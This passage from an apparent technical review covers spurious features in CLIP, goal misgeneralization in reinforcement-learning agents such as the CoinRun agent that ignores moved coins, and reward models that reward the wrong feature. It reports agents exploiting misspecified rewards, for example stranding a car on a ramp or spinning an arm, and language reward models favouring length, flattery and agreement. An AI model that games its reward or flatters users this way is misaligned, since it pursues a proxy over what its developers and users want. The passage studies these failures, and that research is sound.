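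| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The comparison reversed, and each selecting model had a gap 10 to 12 points larger on the groups it had selected. The other ImageNet models also did worse on the groups the ResNet-50 selected, so the models trained on ImageNet share some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn different spurious features from different kinds of training data. In the examples they list, the two selecting models agreed on the easy background for eight of nine animals but on the hard one for only two.

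CounterAnimal therefore can't show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. It is better evidence that CLIP also relies on them, since the two larger CLIP models had gaps of 13 to 15 points whichever model was used to choose the groups. A fairer comparison would select the groups by how often each background occurs in the training data.

Wang and colleagues also found that the gap depended on the wording of the prompt. For the CLIP model used for selection, the gap fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points when they replaced the single selection prompt with OpenAI's 80 prompts.

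### Planting a cue in captioned pictures

One possible defence of CLIP is that learning from captions protects it from spurious features. Wang and colleagues argue against this with a linear model. Pictures and captions both carry a core feature, with average size 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and a spurious feature of average size $\mu$ that matches the label with probability $p$. Under a simplified version of CLIP's loss, the trained model misclassifies more than half of the pictures in which the two features conflict once

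$$2\mu p > 2 + \sigma^2$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p$ is close to 1, a spurious feature just over 1.5 times the size of the core feature is enough. The loss rewards any feature that varies together in pictures and captions, as the background does whenever it accompanies the object. The argument does not involve memorization.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each with a background colour that matched the class 80% of the time. In the conflicting test pictures, the background had a colour associated with another class. The results for ViT-B/16 were:

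| Training | Usual colours | Conflicting colours |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary training on class labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |
| CLIP's loss, captions naming the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| CLIP's loss, captions naming object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |

CLIP's loss gave almost no protection when the captions named the colour, and only a little when they didn't. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder fell below 6% on conflicting colours with all three kinds of training. The experiment shows that CLIP readily picks up a spurious cue from a skewed dataset, but it cannot show the effect of model size because it tested only two models, and their architectures differ.

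### How much of the gap comes from the background

An animal's background often correlates with its pose, size or appearance. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and brown in summer, so they look different in pictures on snow than in pictures on grass. A flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in the water is usually standing. CounterAnimal's hard group may therefore contain animals that are harder to recognize, as well as less helpful backgrounds.

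Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out the animals and placing them on grey. The gap for CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the background. The gap was similar, at 8.8 points, when they chose the cut-out without using the correct label. They also report that the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask marking the object. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input.

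Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of a picture into clusters and blocks CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time. If $s$ is the similarity between the picture and a class name, and $s_k$ is the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked, the importance of the cluster is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

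A mistake counts as background-driven if the clusters that mattered most for the wrong answer overlap mainly with the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, and 6.2% and 7.3% of those mistakes, respectively, were background-driven. That is 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background-driven mistakes make up 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of the other mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

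The two estimates differ because the methods measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues assign each mistake to either the object or the background. If CLIP gives jaguar and cheetah similar scores and the grass determines which one it picks, the animal may still dominate the importance map, so the method misses the background's influence. Removing the background would reveal that influence, but Rubinstein and colleagues also enlarged the animals, which could narrow the gap on its own. Imperfect cut-outs could also bias their result in either direction. Their 6.5 points is the better estimate of the background's contribution, though a rough one.

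The same doubt applies to *Spuriosity Rankings*, where the gaps for individual ImageNet classes correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models. The models may have learned the same cues, but the pictures with weak spurious features may also have been harder to classify in some classes. Researchers still interpret CounterAnimal's gap as a sign of background reliance, including in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of images.

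### Size and data once errors are separated

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR to vary the background while keeping the object the same. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. They then altered these 33,000 pictures, for example by shrinking or rotating the object.

Changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 24 points. The background drove 15.6% of mistakes, more than double the share on CounterAnimal. Some of the accuracy loss may come from flaws in the edited pictures.

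The table shows results for seven of the 18 models tested. The last two columns multiply each model's error rate by the share of its errors that the background caused.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of errors from background | Background errors, all pictures | Same, with shrunken objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
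| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 38.4% |

A larger model trained on LAION-2B made no fewer background-driven mistakes on objects of normal size, but somewhat fewer when the objects were small and the background filled most of the picture. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone does not remove reliance on backgrounds, and these figures support that conclusion.

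They also conclude that curated training data reduces reliance on backgrounds. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the one trained on DataComp-1B had the lowest rate of background-driven mistakes, but the one trained on OpenAI's data was close behind. Among the ViT-B/32 models, the DataComp-1B model did considerably worse than OpenAI's, although the two also processed images at different resolutions. Curated data improves overall accuracy more clearly than it reduces reliance on backgrounds.

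Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, reach a more favourable conclusion about size. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's internal representation of a picture into many components that people can often interpret, to find what contributes to the score for a class name. If component $j$ has activation $a_j$ and the picture's score is $y$, its contribution is approximately

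$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This estimates how much the score would fall if the component were switched off. Many of the unexpected contributions came from language. For example, CLIP may treat a cabbage as evidence for a cabbage butterfly because of the butterfly's name. Others came from written words in the picture or quirks of the training data.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether CLIP scored real examples of a class above distractors that showed only the spurious concept. Larger models, up to ViT-H/14, separated the two better but still failed in some cases. Classifying images by class name was also less prone to a dataset's spurious correlations than using a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. In a skin-lesion task, the linear classifier amplified shortcuts in its training images, much as fitting CLIP to ImageNet reduced its effective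 robustness.

These findings about size are compatible. A larger CLIP model can become better at telling a butterfly from a cabbage, and so pass Dreyer and colleagues' test, while the background still causes the same share of its remaining mistakes. CounterAnimal's gap in points similarly shrinks with size because larger models make fewer mistakes of every kind. Someone choosing a model for wildlife photographs would care about the number of mistakes, but the share is the better measure of whether larger models have stopped using the background.

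The model family matters too. On COVAR's new backgrounds, the largest SigLIP 2 model that Agarwal and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 63.3%, higher than that of the LAION-trained bigG. Yet the background drove 25.3% of the SigLIP 2 model's mistakes, or 9.3% of all pictures, compared with 6.8% of all pictures for bigG. In the 2026 comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, the SigLIP families were also the ones in which larger models did much worse on UrbanCars.

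## Agents and reward models that value the wrong feature

A classifier that relies on a spurious cue produces wrong labels. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring reward) can act on such a cue, pursuing something that only accompanied the reward in training. The error can also start in the reward itself, when a network learns it from examples and assigns value to the wrong feature.

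### Policies, value functions and critics

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and training looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. The value function gives the total future reward that a policy can expect from a state $s$:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

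Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Actor–critic methods train two networks together, often with shared early layers. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. When an action leads from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, the simplest version computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

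A positive $\delta_t$ means the action turned out better than the critic had predicted, so training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. Training also moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards received. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic.

A spurious value feature is one that a value function or learned reward function assigns value to because it accompanied reward in training. If every coin in training lies next to a wall, the wall predicts reward as well as the coin does. A critic can then assign high value to the wall without making any error in training.

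### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In the usual training set of 100,000 generated levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

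Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so how often it collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it is looking for one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

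*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison more direct by hiding the coin. Its agent, which had a different network and training algorithm, earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have had a small influence on their agent.

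### The critic's value for the wall

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic separately because the actor's behaviour does not show what the critic learned. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

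Discounting alone would explain little of the rise in the critic's value estimate towards the end of the level. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a coin 100 steps away is worth about 9.0 of its 10 points. The rest of the rise probably reflects the risk of dying on the way to the coin. Little of that risk remained near the end of the level, so in training the end was a reliable sign of an almost certain reward, and the critic carried the estimate over to images in which the coin was missing.

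Langosco and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they caution that this does not rule out some influence from the coin. The comparison of images with and without a coin is stronger evidence because it directly changes whether the coin is present.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. If it were seeking the states that the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. They conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right.

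That conclusion seems secure for the critic but is more open to interpretation for the actor, because training episodes ended at the coin and the agent never had a chance to learn what to do beyond the wall. It may have kept running more from habit than in pursuit of a goal. The disagreement between the two networks still matters for predicting an agent's behaviour from its critic. They generalized differently from training even though they shared image-processing layers, and Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

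The agent in these tests trained on levels with no exceptions, so it had none to memorize. It resembles the Waterbirds network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained with every bird on its matching background.

### How many exceptions an agent needs

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which some had a randomly placed coin. These levels serve as a minority group, because running to the end no longer guarantees the reward. When just 2% of levels were of this kind, the agent went for the coin far more often, and larger shares increased this further. If this experiment used the standard 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 exceptions, far more than the 240 minority examples in Waterbirds.

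The 2% figure does not hold for other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze tasks and varied the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10%. They trained their standard agents on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture, which corresponds to ordinary classifier training.

| Task | Usual levels | Exceptions | Share at which standard training learned the right goal |
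|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the last task, agents earn reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in the usual levels, so collecting every key works well there but wastes time in the exceptions. Below the thresholds, agents in the two cheese tasks still reliably reached the corner or the dish, so they had learned to navigate but were heading for the wrong place.

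Memorization does not explain these failures well, because the program generated new levels throughout training. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the game received a new level in every training cycle, an agent in the cheese tasks would have seen about 1.6 million levels. With a 1% share of exceptions, about 16,000 of those levels would have been exceptions, yet agents in the corner task still ran to the corner. This setup is closer to the one LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze, in which a network is trained on fresh data.

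Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a simple reason why rare exceptions may have so little effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and following the cue is the best strategy in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of levels. An agent that always follows the cue then falls short of the best possible average return by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha$$

When 1% of cases are exceptions, an agent that never looks for the cheese can come within 0.01 of perfect. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore settle on such an agent, and the experiments show that this does happen.

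Longer training helped a little. In the dish task with 0.1% exceptions, agents gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When exceptions were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the team's alternative methods achieved in 200 million. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues saw a similar delay in language models.

The prominence of the cue also mattered. An agent in the dish task sees the maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiment six grids showed the dish and only one showed the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the dish's six grids to one, standard training became fairly robust even with few exceptions. The extra copies add no information, but they make the dish easier to learn from, like the enlarged spurious feature in Idrissi and colleagues' artificial task.

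Exceptions can also be too mild to help. In another maze task, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for that part of the maze still earned reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere when Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the last 20% of each level.

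### Choosing levels by regret

Standard training gives exceptions no more weight than their frequency. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trains more often on levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\theta$ the level. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so training concentrates on the exceptions, much as group DRO does but without group labels. Using regret instead of low return also keeps training away from mazes in which walls cut off the cheese, since no agent could do better there.

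In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were exceptions. The strongest method made altered copies of high-regret levels and computed the best possible return exactly. It succeeded on all three tasks at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to 0.001%.

The best possible return can be calculated exactly only in simple games. The more realistic version of the method estimates it as the highest return the agent has ever had in that level, which is misleading if the agent has never done well there. In the keys task, making altered copies of levels with this estimate worked worse than standard training. Like reweighting, the method also needs examples that break the correlation. These must either appear in the original levels or come from the alterations.

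### Network size and agents

None of these results show whether a larger agent would need more exceptions or fewer. A limited search found no experiment that varies network size while keeping the training levels and a spurious value feature fixed. The CoinRun failure appeared in two networks of different sizes, but they also differed in training algorithm and memory.

The closest study to this question is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained agents in four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) with nine rewards that each differed slightly from what the designer wanted. They varied the width and depth of the actor and critic together, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also used longer training, finer control and better observations as measures of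 capability.

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of those five. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Small networks slowed highway traffic slightly to let a car merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept traffic there fast but left the car's passengers stuck. But in the Atari game Riverraid, agents with more parameters generally flew better, and the points they gained by surviving longer also counted towards the true goal.

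This problem differs from CoinRun's because Pan and colleagues put the error in the reward itself. An agent that stops the car is doing what its training rewarded, and a larger network found a better way to earn that reward. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and in levels with a moved coin an agent earned more by going to the coin. Greater capacity could therefore help in CoinRun if it makes the extra reward in rare levels easier to find, or it could do nothing if the network learns the cue first and then gets too little signal to correct it. The results of Pan and colleagues cannot show which would happen.

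### Rewards learned from preferences

For many tasks nobody can write down the reward, so developers train a network to predict it from comparisons. A person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. The reward model gives each attempt a score $\hat r$, and training fits the scores to the choices with the formula

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(B)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

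A reward model is fit by logistic regression on the difference between two scores. This makes it a classifier of pairs, and like any classifier it can pick up a spurious feature. An agent then trains on the reward model's scores.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a reward model looks accurate. In their three main simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target (Reacher), a robot has to feed a person with a spoon, and a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. They made attempts of varying quality by mixing random actions into a skilled policy. They then used each task's known true reward to label which attempt in a pair was better, so the labels contained no human error. With all pairs of 324 attempts, the reward model had 52,326 comparisons to learn from.

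| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so the failures came from the reward and not from the agent's training. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. More comparisons raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but they hardly helped in the scratching task.

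In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and the force it uses. The reward model also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joints' rotation speed as distractor features. In the training attempts, high rotation speed coincided slightly more often with high reward, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. The agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast.

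A small error of this kind can have almost no effect on test accuracy. As an invented example, suppose a learned reward is $-d + 0.01v$, where $d$ is distance from the target and $v$ is speed. If the recorded attempts have distances between 0 and 1 and speeds up to 10, speed adds at most 0.1 and seldom changes which attempt scores higher. But an agent that spins at a speed of 200 gains 2 points from speed, more than it could lose by staying away from the target. The held-out comparisons contained no such spinning, so they could not reveal the error. Unlike an image classifier, an agent can seek out the conditions under which its reward is wrong.

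When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, performance improved drastically in Reacher but not in the feeding task, because there the model misused a feature that the reward really depends on. In most recorded attempts, the robot approached the person's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance, so the robot pushed the spoon towards and even behind the head.

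The reward model failed to learn the scratching task even without distractors and with all the relevant measurements available. A good scratch depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, and the model learned to recognize one only after Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, in which the core feature is also a combination of inputs.

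### Larger reward networks

Tien and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model, tuning the training settings for each size. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the full set of comparisons. In Reacher with the full set, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse.

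One comparison suggests how a larger model can seem better and guide an agent worse. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a measure that ignores differences which would not change the best policy. The result depends on which states one includes:

| Hidden layers of the reward model | Distance on the states in its training data | Distance on the states the agent visited |
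|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger model was closer to the true reward on familiar states and further from it on the states the agent reached. This resembles the 2020 width sweeps, in which average error fell as worst-group error rose, but the cause may differ. The smaller network fitted between 95% and 99% of its training comparisons on the full sets, so reward models can fail in this way without memorizing everything. The table compares only two sizes, and the two models led agents to different states, so the result is weak evidence of a general effect of size. It is still a reason not to trust held-out accuracy when choosing the size of a reward model.

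### Length and style in language reward models

Developers of chatbots use reward models to score answers, and length is the best-known spurious feature. People often prefer the longer of two answers, but not always because it contains more, so a model can learn to reward length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists many other features that reward models score highly, including confident wording, agreement with the user and particular positions in a list of answers. It argues that correcting for one feature can shift training pressure onto correlated ones. After a correction for length, the most likely substitutes are flattery and a confident tone.

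A correction meant to weaken the link between an answer's length and its reward can strengthen it instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a correction raised the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark outside the data used for the correction. The correlation does not prove that the model rewards length for its own sake, since longer answers may be better.

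The most useful evidence on model size comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users' votes showed which answer they preferred. They then tested the models on several kinds of comparison.

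Some tests paired a good answer with one that was well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. A model that relies on polish should do badly on these. Loss on these tests fell steadily as the models and the training data grew. On questions with a definite right answer, larger models improved on more of the tests than small ones did, but tests that reflected the tastes of human or AI judges showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because their models became more neutral about stylistic features such as length as training scaled up, while some of the judges still favoured those features.

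If that explanation is right, a larger reward model can depend less on style without scoring higher, because the test itself rewards the spurious feature. But "scaled up" covers both more parameters and more data, and Wang and colleagues suggest that weakness against polished but faulty answers may come from too little training data. Larger models are also better at spotting errors in general, which would improve their results on faulty answers even if they favored good style as much as before. The CLIP comparisons had the same problem.

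The training also differed from the 2020 sweeps by showing each pair of answers only once. This favours large models, because even the 72-billion-parameter model had little chance to memorize the cases in which a short, plain answer won. Reward models for chatbots often start from much smaller sets of human comparisons. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on sets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples, the models that had received more of the earlier large-scale training improved more. This is evidence that pretraining helps reward models, as it helped image classifiers, but the gains were in overall accuracy and do not show how much any model still relied on length.

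## How far the classifier results carry over to learned value

The classifier results apply fairly directly to reward models that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They apply only by analogy to value functions, which learn from experience that the agent collects as it trains.

### The analogy and what it predicts

| Image classification | Value learning |
|---|---|
| Label | Return, the discounted reward that follows a state |
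| Core feature, such as the bird | Source of the reward, such as a coin within reach |
| Spurious feature, such as the background | Feature that accompanied reward, such as the wall beside the coin |
| Minority group, such as waterbirds on land | States that have the feature but bring no reward, such as a wall without a coin |

The counterpart of worst-group error is the largest average gap between the estimated value $\hat V$ and the true value $V$ in any group $g$:

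$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat V(s)-V(s)\big)^2 \mid g\right]$$

Suppose an agent has visited 1,000 states with a wall in view. The return was 1 after 950 of them and 0 after the other 50. A small value network that can detect the wall and little else does best by estimating 0.95 for every state. A large network can start from the same 0.95 and use each state's unique details to correct its estimate, adding 0.05 in 950 cases and subtracting 0.95 in 50. Its training error is then zero, but it still estimates about 0.95 for a new state with a wall but no coin.

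The memorization prediction here is that a large value network may be accurate on every exception it has visited and still value the feature in new ones. This depends on memorization being the fit with the smaller norm, as it was in the minimum-norm argument. It does not imply that large networks overvalue the wall more than small ones, since both give 0.95 here. Size could also cancel the benefit of training more often on rare experiences, as it did with reweighting in the 2020 sweeps, because a network that fits every return exactly has zero squared error whatever the weights.

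Pretraining and varied data lead to the opposite prediction. Like the pretrained classifiers, a network that already represents coins and walls separately could fit all 50 exceptions with one adjustment that carries over to new levels, and a larger network might need fewer exceptions to find that adjustment. Varied levels should also help, because a detail that identifies an exception in one level is useless in others.

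### Network size and irrelevant features in policies

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how network size affects reliance on irrelevant features, but in policies rather than value estimates. They began with the game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding the agent for moving right. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the on-screen timer, which advances as the agent does. Blacking out the scoreboard that contains the timer raised average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

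They then built tasks in which the agent's observation has two parts:

$$o = \big(f(s),\ g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true state. The function $f$ is the same in every level, while $g_\theta$ scrambles the state differently in each level $\theta$. An agent can learn to act from either part in training, but what it learns from $g_\theta$ fails in new levels.

In a linear control task with 1,000 irrelevant inputs, adding width or layers narrowed the performance gap between training levels and new ones, even though the extra linear layers did not let the network express any new policy. Larger networks also did better on new levels in some simulated movement tasks, depending on the activation function, and in CoinRun with unlimited training levels. But extra depth did not help the ResNets, which were much larger image networks, when they were trained on 100 CoinRun levels: those with 50,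 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 out of 10 on new levels.

These results weakly support the opposite of the memorization prediction. However, the irrelevant input in the synthetic tasks changed its meaning from level to level, whereas a spurious value feature has the same relationship to value in nearly all levels. A network could ignore details specific to single levels and still rely on a wall that marks the coin in 98% of them. Song and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether larger networks would help in Q-learning, which learns values.

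### The agent's policy shapes its data

The share of exceptions in a photograph collection stays fixed during training, but the share an agent sees depends on where it goes. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) studied how an agent can create a spurious correlation through its own behaviour, which they call policy confounding.

Their main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then walks to one of two goals at the far end. It earns 1 point at the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 at the other, and loses 0.1 per step. It can see its location throughout but the signal only at the start, so early in training it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location reveals the signal, and its network can stop remembering the signal without losing any reward.

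Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the network uses. A policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action $a$,

$$R^\pi\big(\Phi(s), a\big) \neq R^\pi\big(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a\big)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits and that share the features $\Phi(s)$. The "do" on the right means that someone sets those features from outside, so every state with those features counts, including states the policy never visits. Under the trained policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1 point. If someone placed the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

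Suau and colleagues prove that a policy confounds the representation whenever the trajectories it usually follows let the network drop a variable that the full task requires. The policy itself creates the correlation, even when it is optimal, whereas researchers deliberately built the correlation into the Waterbirds dataset.

They tested this in three gridworlds with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor–critic method that trains on recent experience from the current policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience.

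For the test, Suau and colleagues added ice that pushes the agent from one path in the maze to the other. In another gridworld, Key2Door, the agent must collect a key before opening a door, and in the test it starts near the door without the key. In the third, Diversion, a sign forces the agent onto a row it normally avoids.

In all three, PPO's reward in the altered version rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN kept performing optimally in both versions, but in the maze it also got worse in the altered version when its buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000.

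In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how quickly the exceptions disappear in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. The table describes the cell next to the door, where moving right opens the door.

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits without the key | Advantage of moving right, with key | Advantage of moving right, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
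| 70% | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 0.1% or less | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Waterbirds keeps its 5% of exceptions from the first epoch to the last. Here the minority group almost vanishes as the agent improves.

The last two columns show a possible remedy. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of all states that look the same to the network:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s))$$

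Suau proves that this equals

$$A(s,a) = (1-p)\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of visits to $\Phi(s)$ that consist of this particular state and action, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the rest. As a combination becomes common, $p$ approaches 1 and its influence on training shrinks. A rare combination keeps nearly its full influence. The effect resembles reweighting without group labels.

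PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three gridworlds, while those trained on raw Q-values did badly. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in 2023. Suau suspects that the cause was the common practice of rescaling the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect of $1-p$. In Key2Door, turning rescaling on did make agents fail the test.

In the maze, the agent trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes, so some of its success may come from more varied data. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments, since all three gridworlds were built to expose the problem. Training on advantages cannot help with an exception that the agent never visits.

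Policy confounding makes an agent more likely to rely on the wrong feature, and the gridworld experiments measure this effect. It also makes memorization less important, because an agent that no longer encounters exceptions has none to memorize. A small network can fail in the same way. The experiments compare algorithms, buffers, noise and batch sizes, so they provide no evidence about network size.

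### Training on the network's own estimates

A classifier's labels stay fixed during training, but the targets in temporal-difference (TD) learning change as the network learns. TD learning moves each value estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. The difference between the target and the current estimate is the TD error, $\delta_t$.

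Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the next state has a wall but no coin. If the network values that state at 0.8 instead of 0, and the step into it brings no reward, the target for the state before it is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Once the network fits that target, the state one step earlier gets a target of 0.648. Ten steps before the wall, the false value is still about 0.28, even if no wall is in view.

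These estimates are wrong but consistent with each other. When a state valued at 0.72 is followed by no reward and a state valued at 0.8, the TD error is zero. The mistake produces a TD error only when the episode ends at the wall without a reward.

False values can therefore spread backwards along a route. Whether they also spread to similar states elsewhere depends on how much training on one state changes the estimates for others. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this interference and measure it for two inputs $u$ and $v$ as

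$$\bar\rho_{u,v} = \nabla_w f(u)^\top\, \nabla_w f(v)$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $w$ its weights. When this number is large and positive, an update that raises the output for $u$ also raises it for $v$.

Bengio and colleagues compared classification and value learning on the same images. The classifiers saw whole images of house numbers or everyday objects. The value-learning agents started with a small window at the centre of the image and could move it to reveal more before naming the class. Given enough training images, low interference tended to go with better generalization to new images in the classifiers but worse generalization in the agents. When training sets of all sizes were pooled, the relationship for value learning was too weak to show a clear trend.

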